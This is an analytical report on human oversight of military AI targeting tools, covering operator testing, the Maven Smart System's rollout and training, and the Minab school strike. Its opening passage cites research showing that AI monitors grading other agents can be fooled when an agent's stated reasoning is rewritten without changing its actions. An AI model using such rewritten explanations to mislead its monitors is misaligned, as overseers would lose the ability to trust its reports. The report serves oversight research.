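A log of the agent's actions and sources is safer evidence than its own written explanation, which is not enough by itself. Richard and colleagues cite research on AI models that grade other agents' work, which found that rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, could raise false-positive rates by up to 90 per cent. People may be easier or harder to fool than these models.

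#### When to interrupt

The software works too fast for people to approve every step, so someone has to decide which steps must wait for approval. The type of action is a poor guide, because two actions of the same type can have very different consequences. In one scenario, the software proposes moving two units. Moving the maintenance unit would do little harm, but moving the unit that screens the main attack an hour before the attack begins would leave the attacking force exposed. Richard and colleagues suggest checking high-consequence actions against explicit rules before the software can carry them out.

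A commander could reasonably make the software stop for approval whenever it changes its priorities, because new intelligence and a misreading of the commander's intent can produce the same change, and only someone who knows the intent can tell which has happened. But each stop adds an approval, and officers who approve hundreds of routine steps may no longer read them. Approval rates rise both when the software improves and when officers become careless, so Richard and colleagues want units to record when operators reject a recommendation, and why.

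#### How to test the person and the software together

Richard and colleagues exclude operator testing from their study, partly because nobody can judge whether an operator relies too much on a system without knowing how well the system performs. This suggests first testing the software alone, by running it many times from the same starting point to see how much its plans vary, and then adding the crew.

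Recorded runs would let examiners show every candidate the same sequence of steps, including the same mistakes. This works for testing whether candidates notice an error. But a recording can't respond when a candidate intervenes, so examiners would need a live simulation to test whether candidates can take over.

### What a qualification test would have to include

Neither the Air Force nor the Army has announced a qualification test for battle managers who work with such software. The test outlined here is inferred from the DASH results, Richard and colleagues' analysis, and the earlier experiments on reliance.

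| Condition | What the examiner does | What the crew must do |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Adds an unworkable option, removes a good one, and corrupts a step in the middle of a run | Find the errors without rejecting sound options |
| Lost data link | Cuts one feed and replays old data on another | Notice, and identify which conclusions no longer hold |
| Time pressure | Adds problems until the crew cannot check everything | Check the most dangerous first and report what remains unchecked |
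| Changed orders | Alters the rules of engagement during a run | Stop and correct work already under way |
| Return to manual work | Switches the software off partway through a problem | Finish the plan to the required standard |

The planted errors need to vary because trainees in the Berlin experiments became warier only of the kind of failure they had met. Changed orders already have a precedent in DASH. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* reports that the rules of engagement changed during the scenario in a July 2026 round.

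The return to manual work may become the hardest part. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Ohlund said that a person "on the loop" would just make some final decisions after the computer had recommended, prioritised and sequenced the options. Someone who works that way every day gets little practice at building a plan.

Before using the test to qualify anyone, the Air Force should find out whether crews using the software produce better plans than crews or software alone. Crews would solve comparable problems with and without the software, in random order so that practice did not favour either condition, and the software would also solve them alone. Markers who did not know the source of each plan would score all three sets. If the software alone did better than crews using it, the crews would be rejecting good advice or adding errors, and the Air Force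 would need to find out which before it wrote a training course.

A short test would prove little about an individual crew. A crew that catches nine out of ten planted errors might, in the long run, catch anywhere from about 56 to almost 100 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that a crew misses fewer than one error in ten, examiners would need to see it catch 29 in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. With three errors in each 45-minute run, that would take ten runs, or seven and a half hours in the simulator.

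Waiting for natural errors would take far longer, because a tool that is right 97 per cent of the time would have to produce about 970 options to make 29 mistakes. Planting errors saves time but makes them much more common than they would be in service, so crews will probably be more alert in the test than on an ordinary night shift. Examiners could reduce this problem by including long runs without planted errors and counting how often the crew rejects good options.

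Examiners should also compare mistakes across crews. If one crew in twenty misses a stale data feed, that crew needs more practice, but if fifteen miss it, the display probably needs a clearer warning.

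## The Maven Smart System and its 100,000 users

While the US Air Force was testing AI for battle managers in a Las Vegas office, the rest of the US military was giving out accounts on the Maven Smart System, which already did similar work in real operations. The software company Palantir builds the system for the Pentagon, and more than 100,000 people were using it by September 2026. Public documents explain fairly well how a Marine gets an account, but they are much less clear about what the Marine has to prove before helping to choose a target.

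### From a yellow box to a strike

Maven is the name of both a Pentagon programme and the software most users see. The programme, Project Maven, was founded in 2017, and its products include computer-vision models that find objects in images. The software, the Maven Smart System, shows the models' detections on a map with other data. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. It relies heavily on Palantir's documents, official demonstrations and interviews in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, so much of it comes from people who built or sell the system.

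US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson. Maven can combine drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents with the positions of friendly forces and civilians. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

Suppose a drone films the truck from the earlier example. A vision model finds it and draws a yellow box around it, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. If a user selects the truck as a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or ground units that could hit it, and the user compares their distance, fuel and time to strike. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the user can then order the strike from the same screen and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer,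 said staff used to do this by moving detections by hand between eight or nine systems. The military also used Maven in the 2026 war with Iran. Senior officials said it helped to identify the most important targets and choose weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

The demonstrations leave out most of the people who review a strike in the Marine process, such as lawyers and the target validation authority. CSIS reports that analysts still validate the model's labels, but it does not explain where in the software the other reviewers work, or whether Maven would block an order they had not approved. Those reviews probably depend on each command's procedures, which training on the software alone would not teach.

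A box around a vehicle also doesn't show who is inside. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation that the monitoring group Airwars published with The Intercept, describes a 2019 US raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, the model correctly detected a vehicle, which an accuracy test would count as a success, but people drew the wrong conclusion from the detection.

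### What the language models add

Maven's language models let users ask about the battlefield in plain English, upload documents for analysis, and build assistants for particular jobs without writing code. Officials cited in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) say the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Manson that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections. He said they can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action.

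Such outputs are harder to check than a yellow box because there may be no single picture to look at. If a language model generates a claim that supply trucks gather at a farm every third night, an analyst has to reopen dozens of detections to confirm it, and some of those may be wrong too.

CSIS states that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour or judgement, but its evidence is about speed and staffing. For example, an official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Neither figure measures how many targets were correct.

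### From special operators to the whole Marine Corps

Special operators in Somalia were among the first to receive Maven's models, in late 2017. In May 2024 Palantir won a contract to extend the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The system reportedly had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said it had about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by 22 September, after the war with Iran had increased demand (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

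These totals do not show how many people work on targets. Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026). All Marine units have had to report their operations through a Maven application since 7 July 2026 (Military Times, *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool*, 2026). A clerk who files those reports and an analyst who nominates targets may each count as one user.

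The Marine Corps bought its first service-level licence in August 2025. It covered named commands and worked only on the military's secret-level network. Since 1 October 2026, a new licence has let every Marine command, including the reserves, give its people accounts on any network they may use. Terrill reports that about 5,500 Marines used Maven in the month before an August 2026 training summit, so the new licence could increase the number of Marine users several-fold.

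NATO has its own version, which SHAPE, its headquarters for operations in Europe, set up Task Force Maven to introduce. Staffs first used the system in an exercise in May 2025. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reports that it reached initial operating capability in 2026 and is open to everyone in Allied Command Operations, with a wider release to follow. Colonel Arnel David, the task force's director, said that generals and admirals support it and that the obstacle is a "frozen middle" of officers at his own level who would rather stay with PowerPoint. Some of these officers may just dislike change, but others may reasonably want to know the error rates before they use the system, and training that treats all reluctance as something to overcome would not help them.

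### The claim that 20 people matched 2,000

The best-known figure about Maven comes from the Army's XVIII (18th) Airborne Corps and its Scarlet Dragon exercises. CSIS quotes an assessment of the 2023–2024 series, which found that the corps, using a cell of roughly 20 people, had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The earlier cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

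"Performance" here seems to mean speed. Baptist News Global's *AI goes to war and schoolchildren are dead*, an opinion article and a weak source for this, reports that the Iraq cell took 45 minutes to go from finding a target to assessing the strike. Maven's first test took more than 12 hours, and the corps needed four years and ten iterations to match the cell's time. If that is right, the result reflects years of practice as well as the software, and a unit new to the system should not expect to repeat it.

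The published comparison omits how many targets each cell got right and how many civilians were at risk. One cell was fighting a war, while the other was in an exercise. The headcounts may not be comparable either, because the 2,000 may include supporting staff outside the cell and the 20 may exclude the engineers who kept Maven's data flowing. The 100-to-1 ratio may therefore overstate the saving in staff.

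Military leaders then hoped to make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, according to the same article. If 20 people divided that work equally and did nothing else, each person would have 1.2 minutes per decision.

### What training users receive

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps* (2025) explains how to get an account under the first licence. A Marine with access to the secret network registers with the NGA's login service and then requests a Maven account. Someone reviews the request manually, and a Marine who hears nothing within two business days contacts a local representative. The announcement also lists short videos, briefings and an online introduction to Maven, but does not require any of them for an account.

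Units can arrange further training through field service representatives, at NGA headquarters in Virginia, or with visiting teams from the NGA or Palantir. The Marine Corps expected heavy demand for this training and planned to ration it centrally.

The US Army was still designing its Maven courses in March 2026. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026) describes a week of instruction for trainers and plans for an eight-hour, hands-on operator course. Mike Clowser, who leads the training plan, said that Maven was "being fielded so fast" that the Army had to deliver training as quickly as possible. The Army also planned to teach Maven to mid-career officers at its staff college and to combine these efforts in a single training plan.

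NATO trained more than 100 people on the Maven Smart System at its Joint Warfare Centre in Norway in August 2025, with separate training for general users and developers. *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (Joint Warfare Centre, 2025) reports that Palantir's developers also helped write scenarios for a large exercise that autumn.

| Training | Length | Instructors | Individual test announced |
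|---|---|---|---|
| Marine online material | Short videos and briefings, plus an online introduction | None; self-study | None |
| Marine unit training | Set locally | Field representatives, NGA or Palantir | None |
| Army operator course, planned in March 2026 | Eight hours | Army instructors | None |
| NATO training, August 2025 | Not stated | Maven instructors, at least one from SHAPE | None |

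Palantir's staff probably know the software best, but they have a stake in its use, so a lesson on when to distrust Maven should rely on error rates from independent testers.

Staffs also learn by using Maven in exercises. DVIDS's *Closing the Sensor-to-Shooter Gap, One Dynamis Serial at a Time* describes one in which a Marine team worked on ways for lower-level units to use Maven's data when communications were poor. Perez reports in MeriTalk that the Marine Corps planned to include Maven in events that certify the headquarters of joint task forces. These events certify the headquarters as a whole, so a good team can pass with a weak analyst.

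### Access and qualification

An account shows only that its holder belongs to an eligible unit and may use the network, not that the holder can recognise a wrong detection. Neither these announcements nor press reports of the October 2026 Marine message mention a test that users must pass before they get an account or work on live targets. Such a test may still exist, because commands have unpublished rules. Specialists such as mensuration analysts may also need a separate qualification for their work, whatever software they use.

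Eight hours is enough to learn the screens but leaves little time to assess judgement. A student who spent the whole course checking nominations, at ten minutes each, would check 48. If one in five were wrong, the student would see about ten errors, far fewer than the 29 needed to test a battle-management crew.

### When the model behind the screen changes

Anthropic's Claude was Maven's language model until 2026, when the company and the Pentagon disagreed over contract terms. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use", but Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and began moving classified work to other companies' models. Anthropic challenged the label in court. On 10 September, Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael said that about 90 per cent of the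 classified work had moved and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

What analysts had learned about Claude may no longer have applied, though their knowledge of false detections probably stayed valid because Maven's vision models are separate. For example, an analyst might have noticed that the old model often left dates out of its summaries and started checking for them. The new model might include the dates but confuse two villages with similar names. Like the trainees in the Berlin experiments, experienced users may have kept looking only for the kinds of mistake they already knew.

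Somebody also has to retest every assistant users have built for themselves, because the same instructions can produce different results with a different model.

Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than both. This feedback is useful but does not show whether users catch the new models' errors. People may also check a model less carefully if they like it.

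Vincent's report mentions no retraining or requalification, and the Pentagon does not seem to have announced any. Units may have briefed or tested their users without publicising it. No public document describes a qualification for Maven users, so it is unclear what would have lapsed when the model changed.

Model changes will probably become more frequent. Michael wants the military to have several models available, and said that the leading company changes every month, "maybe every week". Retraining 100,000 users with an eight-hour course would take 800,000 hours, or about 400 working years, so nobody will do that for every new model. The military could instead send most users a notice and retest only those who use a language model's output in targeting. Maven would also need to show which model produced each answer, so that analysts know which weaknesses to look for.

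### Should everyone have an account?

A staff that uses Maven every day will not have to learn its menus in a crisis, which is partly why the Army's staff college wants its graduates to know the systems their next units use. Wide use also puts more data in one place, so a planner can look up a battalion's fuel instead of phoning to ask. Ordinary users find faults that developers miss, and a limited trial in the three Marine expeditionary forces produced feedback on how Maven handled data and fitted into staff work. A commander with an account can also open the footage behind a recommendation before approving it, instead of relying on a slide.

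A Marine who has filed fifty reports through Maven may feel like an experienced user without ever having seen a false detection. If the targeting section is short-staffed, a supervisor might move that Marine there because they already have a working account. Shared data can also spread mistakes. If someone enters a wrong grid reference, several staffs will see it, and each may take the others' agreement as confirmation.

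It is unclear whether supervision has kept up with access. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the October message tells Marine commands to name someone to lead Maven's introduction. The reported duties are coordination and support, with no mention of assessing users. Tools that Marines build on approved platforms go through a quarterly compliance assessment, according to Semper Admin Portal's *Enterprise AI, Data, and Software Platforms*, but the assessment seems to concern policy and duplication more than whether the tools give correct answers. A Lawfare article written after the Minab school strike argues that the main problem is the Pentagon's flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not AI is part of it. If so, giving more people access to a faster version of that process could lead to more mistakes.

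Most of these objections are to giving everyone the same powers, so the military could address them while keeping access wide. Anyone with an account could see the map and file reports, but only people who had passed a test could validate detections or nominate targets. Maven may already work like this, but the public documents describe permissions by unit and network, not by task.

### Maven and civilian deaths in Somalia

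Shabibi also compared Airwars' records of strikes in Somalia for the two years before and the two years after Maven arrived there in December 2017, and found no sign that strikes harmed fewer civilians after its arrival. The figures below come from the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for deaths per strike, which is calculated from them.

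| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than in the earlier period, compared with an actual increase of 54. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 in 64 to at least 31 in 153, a difference that could be due to chance.

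Maven may have contributed to the rise in strikes, since one of its purposes is to find more targets. But the rules had changed earlier in 2017, when President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". US forces could then attack anyone they considered a member of the militant group al-Shabab, whereas previously the person also had to threaten the United States, according to The Nation's *Death From Above*. Officers lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes. Because the change came months before Maven arrived, the period before Maven includes time under both the strict and the loose rules. Dividing that period at the rule change would show whether strikes were already increasing.

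It is also unclear how much the troops in Somalia used Maven. Lawfare's review of Manson's book reports that special operators there found the early software useless and disconnected it. Some strikes in the "after" period may therefore have had no help from AI.

The casualty counts are also uncertain. The Intercept (2020) reported that in early 2020, US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia, so Airwars' records are probably a better guide than the official ones. But the two minimums in the table add up to 104 deaths in four years, more than the 91 that Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives as its lower estimate for declared or likely US actions since 2007. The new analysis probably includes strikes that Airwars attributes to US forces with less confidence.

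The method therefore cannot separate Maven's effect from that of the new rules. Shabibi names the policy changes and concedes that measuring AI's role is "nigh impossible" while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The figures weaken any claim that Maven made strikes in Somalia visibly safer, but harm might have been even higher without it. They are also little evidence about the current system. According to Manson, the first models' accuracy was below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain and sometimes below 10 per cent.

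A better study would compare strikes with and without Maven's help under the same rules. This would require a record of how each target was found, which commands probably don't always keep. In February 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven had helped identify targets for air strikes in Iraq, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, according to Airwars. When asked about AI's use in those strikes, Central Command said it "did not know", The Independent reports in *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026).

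## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) naval base, and US military records apparently still listed it as a military site. American staffs were using Maven to choose targets, so people soon argued about whether the software or its users were at fault.

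The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most public information about the causes comes from unnamed officials. A general from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold it until after the midterm elections. It was still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and apparently remained so in late November.

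### Responsibility and the death toll

The United States almost certainly fired the missiles, although it has not officially accepted responsibility. A US military inquiry reached that conclusion in its preliminary findings, reported on 11 March (The Intercept, *Pentagon Report*, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, conceded in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, 2026). In September, a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible for the strike and that the strike was a war crime (AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026).

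Accounts differ on which crime the mission named. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, describes the finding as an indiscriminate attack that resulted from a reckless failure to verify the target. EconoTimes quotes the crime as "making a civilian object the object of an attack". Shalev quotes a passage from the mission's report that supports Rona's version, in which the central fault is the failure to verify the target.

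Published death tolls range from about 156 to 182. The UN mission counted 157 people, including 123 children. Minab's prosecutor gave a total of 156, but the listed victims (120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician) add up to 155. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. But OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026), from March, gives 168 as the reported total for pupils, teachers, staff and others, so someone may have mistaken a total for the number of children. A letter of 13 July from 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cites reports of at least 175 deaths, including about 120 children. The UN mission's figure is probably the most reliable, because its investigators had longer to count and their total nearly matches the prosecutor's, though the two may share sources.

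### How a school stayed on the target list

Satellite images show the school building and the IRGC base in the same compound in 2013 and separated by a fence three years later, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and reports that a play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. Exactly when the school opened is less clear. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the naval base, less than 100 yards away, was still in use.

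The evidence for the next steps comes from unnamed officials, who say the main US target database kept the old military label. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, identifies the database as MIDB. It dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

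In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site seemed to have become a school and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the target database. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote in a letter to the defence secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

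The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence, entrances and play area were already there and one analyst had noticed the change. Old imagery therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Either later reviewers looked at the imagery and missed the signs, or their review did not require them to look.

Accounts conflict on how the site got from the database onto the target list for the first day. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said in March that the compound was probably on a list Central Command had maintained for years. Military lawyers also scrutinise that list. In September, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the school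 site for attack, according to EconoTimes. Both accounts could be true if Maven drew on the older list. Bloomberg's sources probably deserve more weight because they spoke later and were closer to the inquiry. Nobody has published the records that would settle the question.

People then approved the strike. Albergotti's sources said that the target would normally have been reviewed again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Cohen's sources said that databases carried warnings that intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" in a rush to provide targets. The Pentagon has not confirmed this. The missiles hit the school at about 10.45 a.m., an hour after the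 first strikes of the war, according to Amnesty International.

### Was it human failure?

People made the first mistakes in this chain without AI. They labelled the building, did not correct the label, and recorded a warning where target planners would not see it. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can search much more information than a human team. An internet search could have found the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. According to the Arms Control Association, officials told The New York Times in March that new technology probably did not cause the error.

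Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, partly blamed staffing. He told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

A stale record has the strongest evidence of any explanation, since the satellite images support it and nearly every official account includes it. But if Cohen's sources are right, commanders were warned that the data were old, and a stale record does not explain why they went ahead anyway.

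### Was it over-reliance on Maven?

Bloomberg's sources said some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. Maven also reduced work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, and those hours may have included chances to notice the school. An officer who assembles a target file by hand may have to find a recent picture, but can approve a ranked list without looking for one. The ranking may also make a target seem better checked than it is, because a recommendation looks like a new judgement even when it only repeats an old label.

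Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That is probably true, but the person could still have relied too heavily on automation, since automation bias affects people who make final decisions.

The evidence for over-reliance is still thin. It consists mainly of unnamed insiders' opinions of their colleagues, and nobody has published how often staff rejected Maven's recommendations or how long they spent on each. The reported warnings also complicate the argument, because commanders who followed a recommendation but bypassed an alert about old data were not simply trusting the software. They may have knowingly accepted the risk because they were in a hurry.

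### Did cuts to civilian-protection staff matter?

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and assigned around 200 people to map where civilians were before an attack and analyse the risks to them. By July 2026 Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). Bloomberg reported that these specialists did not assess the school site before the strike, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

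This is a serious explanation because such a team starts by asking who lives and works near a target, while the target database records what the military believes the target is. A specialist looking for schools in Minab could have found this one on a public map without knowing the database was wrong.

The size of the team also affects how many targets it can check. If a basic civilian check takes an hour, ten people working 12-hour days could check 1,000 planned targets in a little over eight days, which is feasible during several weeks of planning. One person would need about 83 days. If most of the cuts had already happened by February, the remaining staff could have checked only a small part of the list.

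But nobody has shown that a full team would have examined this building. Commanders might not have sent the team the target, or might have bypassed its advice, as they reportedly bypassed the warnings.

### Was the pace too fast?

Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. Many accounts describe this as 1,000 targets struck in 24 hours, but US forces did not necessarily strike every target Maven suggested. The Decoder also cites a Wall Street Journal report of more than 3,000 targets hit in the first days. By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

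Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that such speed and scale can make meaningful precautions difficult or impossible, and that a force cannot use its own haste as an excuse. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) likewise presents the Iran campaign as an example of speed limiting independent checks. The reported motive of "expediency" fits this explanation well, as does The New Arab's report that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began.

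Speed also has a military rationale. Cooper said that AI lets leaders decide faster than the enemy can react, and a large first strike may destroy weapons before their crews can move or use them. But a school and a naval headquarters are fixed buildings. Unlike the Patriot crews in 2003, who were reacting to an apparent attack, the United States chose when this war began and which targets it needed to hit on the first day. It could have postponed strikes on doubtful buildings until it had checked them, at some risk that the IRGC would move people and equipment out of the real base next door.

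These explanations are compatible. The record was wrong, too few people were available to check it properly, and the pace encouraged everyone to accept it. How much Maven contributed to the error is the least certain part.

### Why a trained approver may still approve

Suppose a list of 1,000 planned targets includes ten buildings that have become schools or clinics since anyone last corrected their records. For each target, the approver's screen shows a military label, coordinates, a picture and the date of the last review. Because the ten wrong records look like the other 990, an approver who sends back 50 targets that feel wrong will do no better than one who picks 50 at random, catching an average of 0.5 of the ten errors.

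Training helps people use signs of error, but in this example the screen shows none. Albergotti's sources made a similar point about Minab, saying that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt it unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. The neighbouring base would have made the label more convincing. The crew of the Vincennes, by contrast, had the correct altitude in the ship's system.

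The review date could also mislead a careful approver. If staff revalidated the school without a new image, its record may have looked recent even though the evidence in it was old. A display of data age therefore has to show when a sensor last observed the building. It could show the last validation date beside that, but the two dates should look different.

Now suppose the display does show the age of the imagery, and 300 of the 1,000 targets, including all ten wrong ones, have pictures more than five years old. The approver could send those 300 back for review without knowing anything about Minab. At ten minutes each, reviewers could compare them with new images in 50 hours, or just over four 12-hour shifts.

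The warning becomes less useful as it appears more often. The Decoder reports that some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old. If 900 of the 1,000 targets carried a warning, a commander could learn little from any one warning and might start to ignore them. Checking 900 targets would take 150 hours, which six reviewers could still finish in a little over two days if they had recent images.

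If Cohen's sources are right, the senior commanders in the Minab case were in a better position than the approver in the first example, because they had warnings. Reviewers below them may not have seen those warnings. The commanders probably did not need training to understand an "out of date" warning. They needed more time, more reviewers or a rule that stopped them. For example, the software could block any planned target without a recent image unless a named commander overrode the block and recorded the reason. Each override would have to apply to only one target, so that a hurried commander could not clear 900 warnings at once.

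### Where the error could have stopped

| Step | Status | Remedy that might have worked | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The building becomes a school | Established; opening date unclear | Maintainers schedule a new look at every listed site | Many sites and few analysts |
| The main database keeps the military label | Reported by unnamed officials | A named maintainer for each record, and an expiry date | Staff may renew records without looking |
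| The 2019 note stays in a separate tool | Reported by unnamed officials | Connected databases; training in how to report a correction | Somebody still has to act on the note |
| The site reaches the first day's list | Disputed, especially Maven's role | A display of image age; an automatic check against public maps | Public maps can be wrong too |
| Reviewers pass the site | Reported by unnamed officials; vetting unclear | More reviewers, civilian-harm specialists, compulsory vetting | They need recent images |
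| Commanders bypass the warnings | Reported by unnamed officials | A slower pace; a block on planned targets with old data | Commanders can override it |

Automatically suspending a target after any credible note that the site might be civilian, until somebody resolved the note, would have done more good than connecting the databases. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never had a link to the main one, but a link might only have placed the analyst's remark among thousands of others. A suspension in 2019 would have hardly affected military operations, since the military was not about to attack Minab. Kaine asked the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting such concerns and what review must follow, which may prove more useful than asking whether the two tools could exchange data.

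Operator training was most likely to help during the reviews after 2019, because signs of a school were visible by then and one analyst had recognised them. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) mentions sports markings as well as the playground. Reviewers could practise on former military sites, mixed with some still in military use so that they do not learn to reject everything. It is unclear how much training the actual reviewers had, so nobody outside the inquiry can tell whether poor training contributed. In their letter, the senators ask whether the department has enough targeting staff and training for a large war.

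More reviewers would have helped only if they examined new evidence. A former senior defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that a building in the target database may not get another review until a strike is under consideration. At that point, reviewers who all read the same record would probably make the same mistake.

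### What Central Command changed

Central Command responded partly by using more AI. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts decide whether a building has a military or civilian use. The command also added more public information about civilian activity and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

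These changes address the error at Minab fairly directly. Albergotti's sources say that, before the changes, software that compares satellite images in detail would normally have examined a planned target only if a human reviewer had noticed something odd. An automatic check does not depend on a reviewer's suspicion, and a comparison with a public map might have flagged the school in seconds.

However, Maven still cannot correct the main database. If an analyst uses Maven to establish that a building is a clinic but nobody updates the database, the error remains there even though another system holds the correction, as happened after 2019. A different command, or software that reads only the database, could then select the clinic again. Maintainers should therefore be required to copy each correction to the main database and confirm that it has arrived.

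An AI check can also repeat the error it is supposed to catch. Suppose 10 of 1,000 records are wrong, and the checking software finds 90 per cent of wrong labels when it has independent evidence. If it has that evidence for all ten, it will miss one. If it has it for only two and relies on the same outdated records for the other eight, it will miss about eight. The approver may then be more confident in those eight than before, because two systems seem to agree. A language model that summarises a file may also omit the sentence that would have made the checking software raise a flag.

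Public information can also be incomplete or false. A small school may not be on any map, and an enemy could invent a school listing to protect a barracks.

Central Command could test the new checks by running them on old target files that contain known mistakes. The test should include records for which every source available to the software is wrong, because those cases most need a person to look at new imagery. No results from such a test seem to be public. Officials and outside experts told Bloomberg they still worried about deadly errors from outdated intelligence.

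AI could nevertheless help protect civilians better. Lauren Spink of the nonprofit Center for Civilians in Conflict told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*) that it might help militaries improve their record, though she wants people to remain accountable. That would work best if specialists used the software to check more sites, because if it replaces them, there may be nobody left who can tell when it is wrong.

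### Assessment after the strike

US forces normally assess a notable strike in three stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the weapons hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts review all relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened and how it affected the mission. The Defense Intelligence Agency usually does this work.

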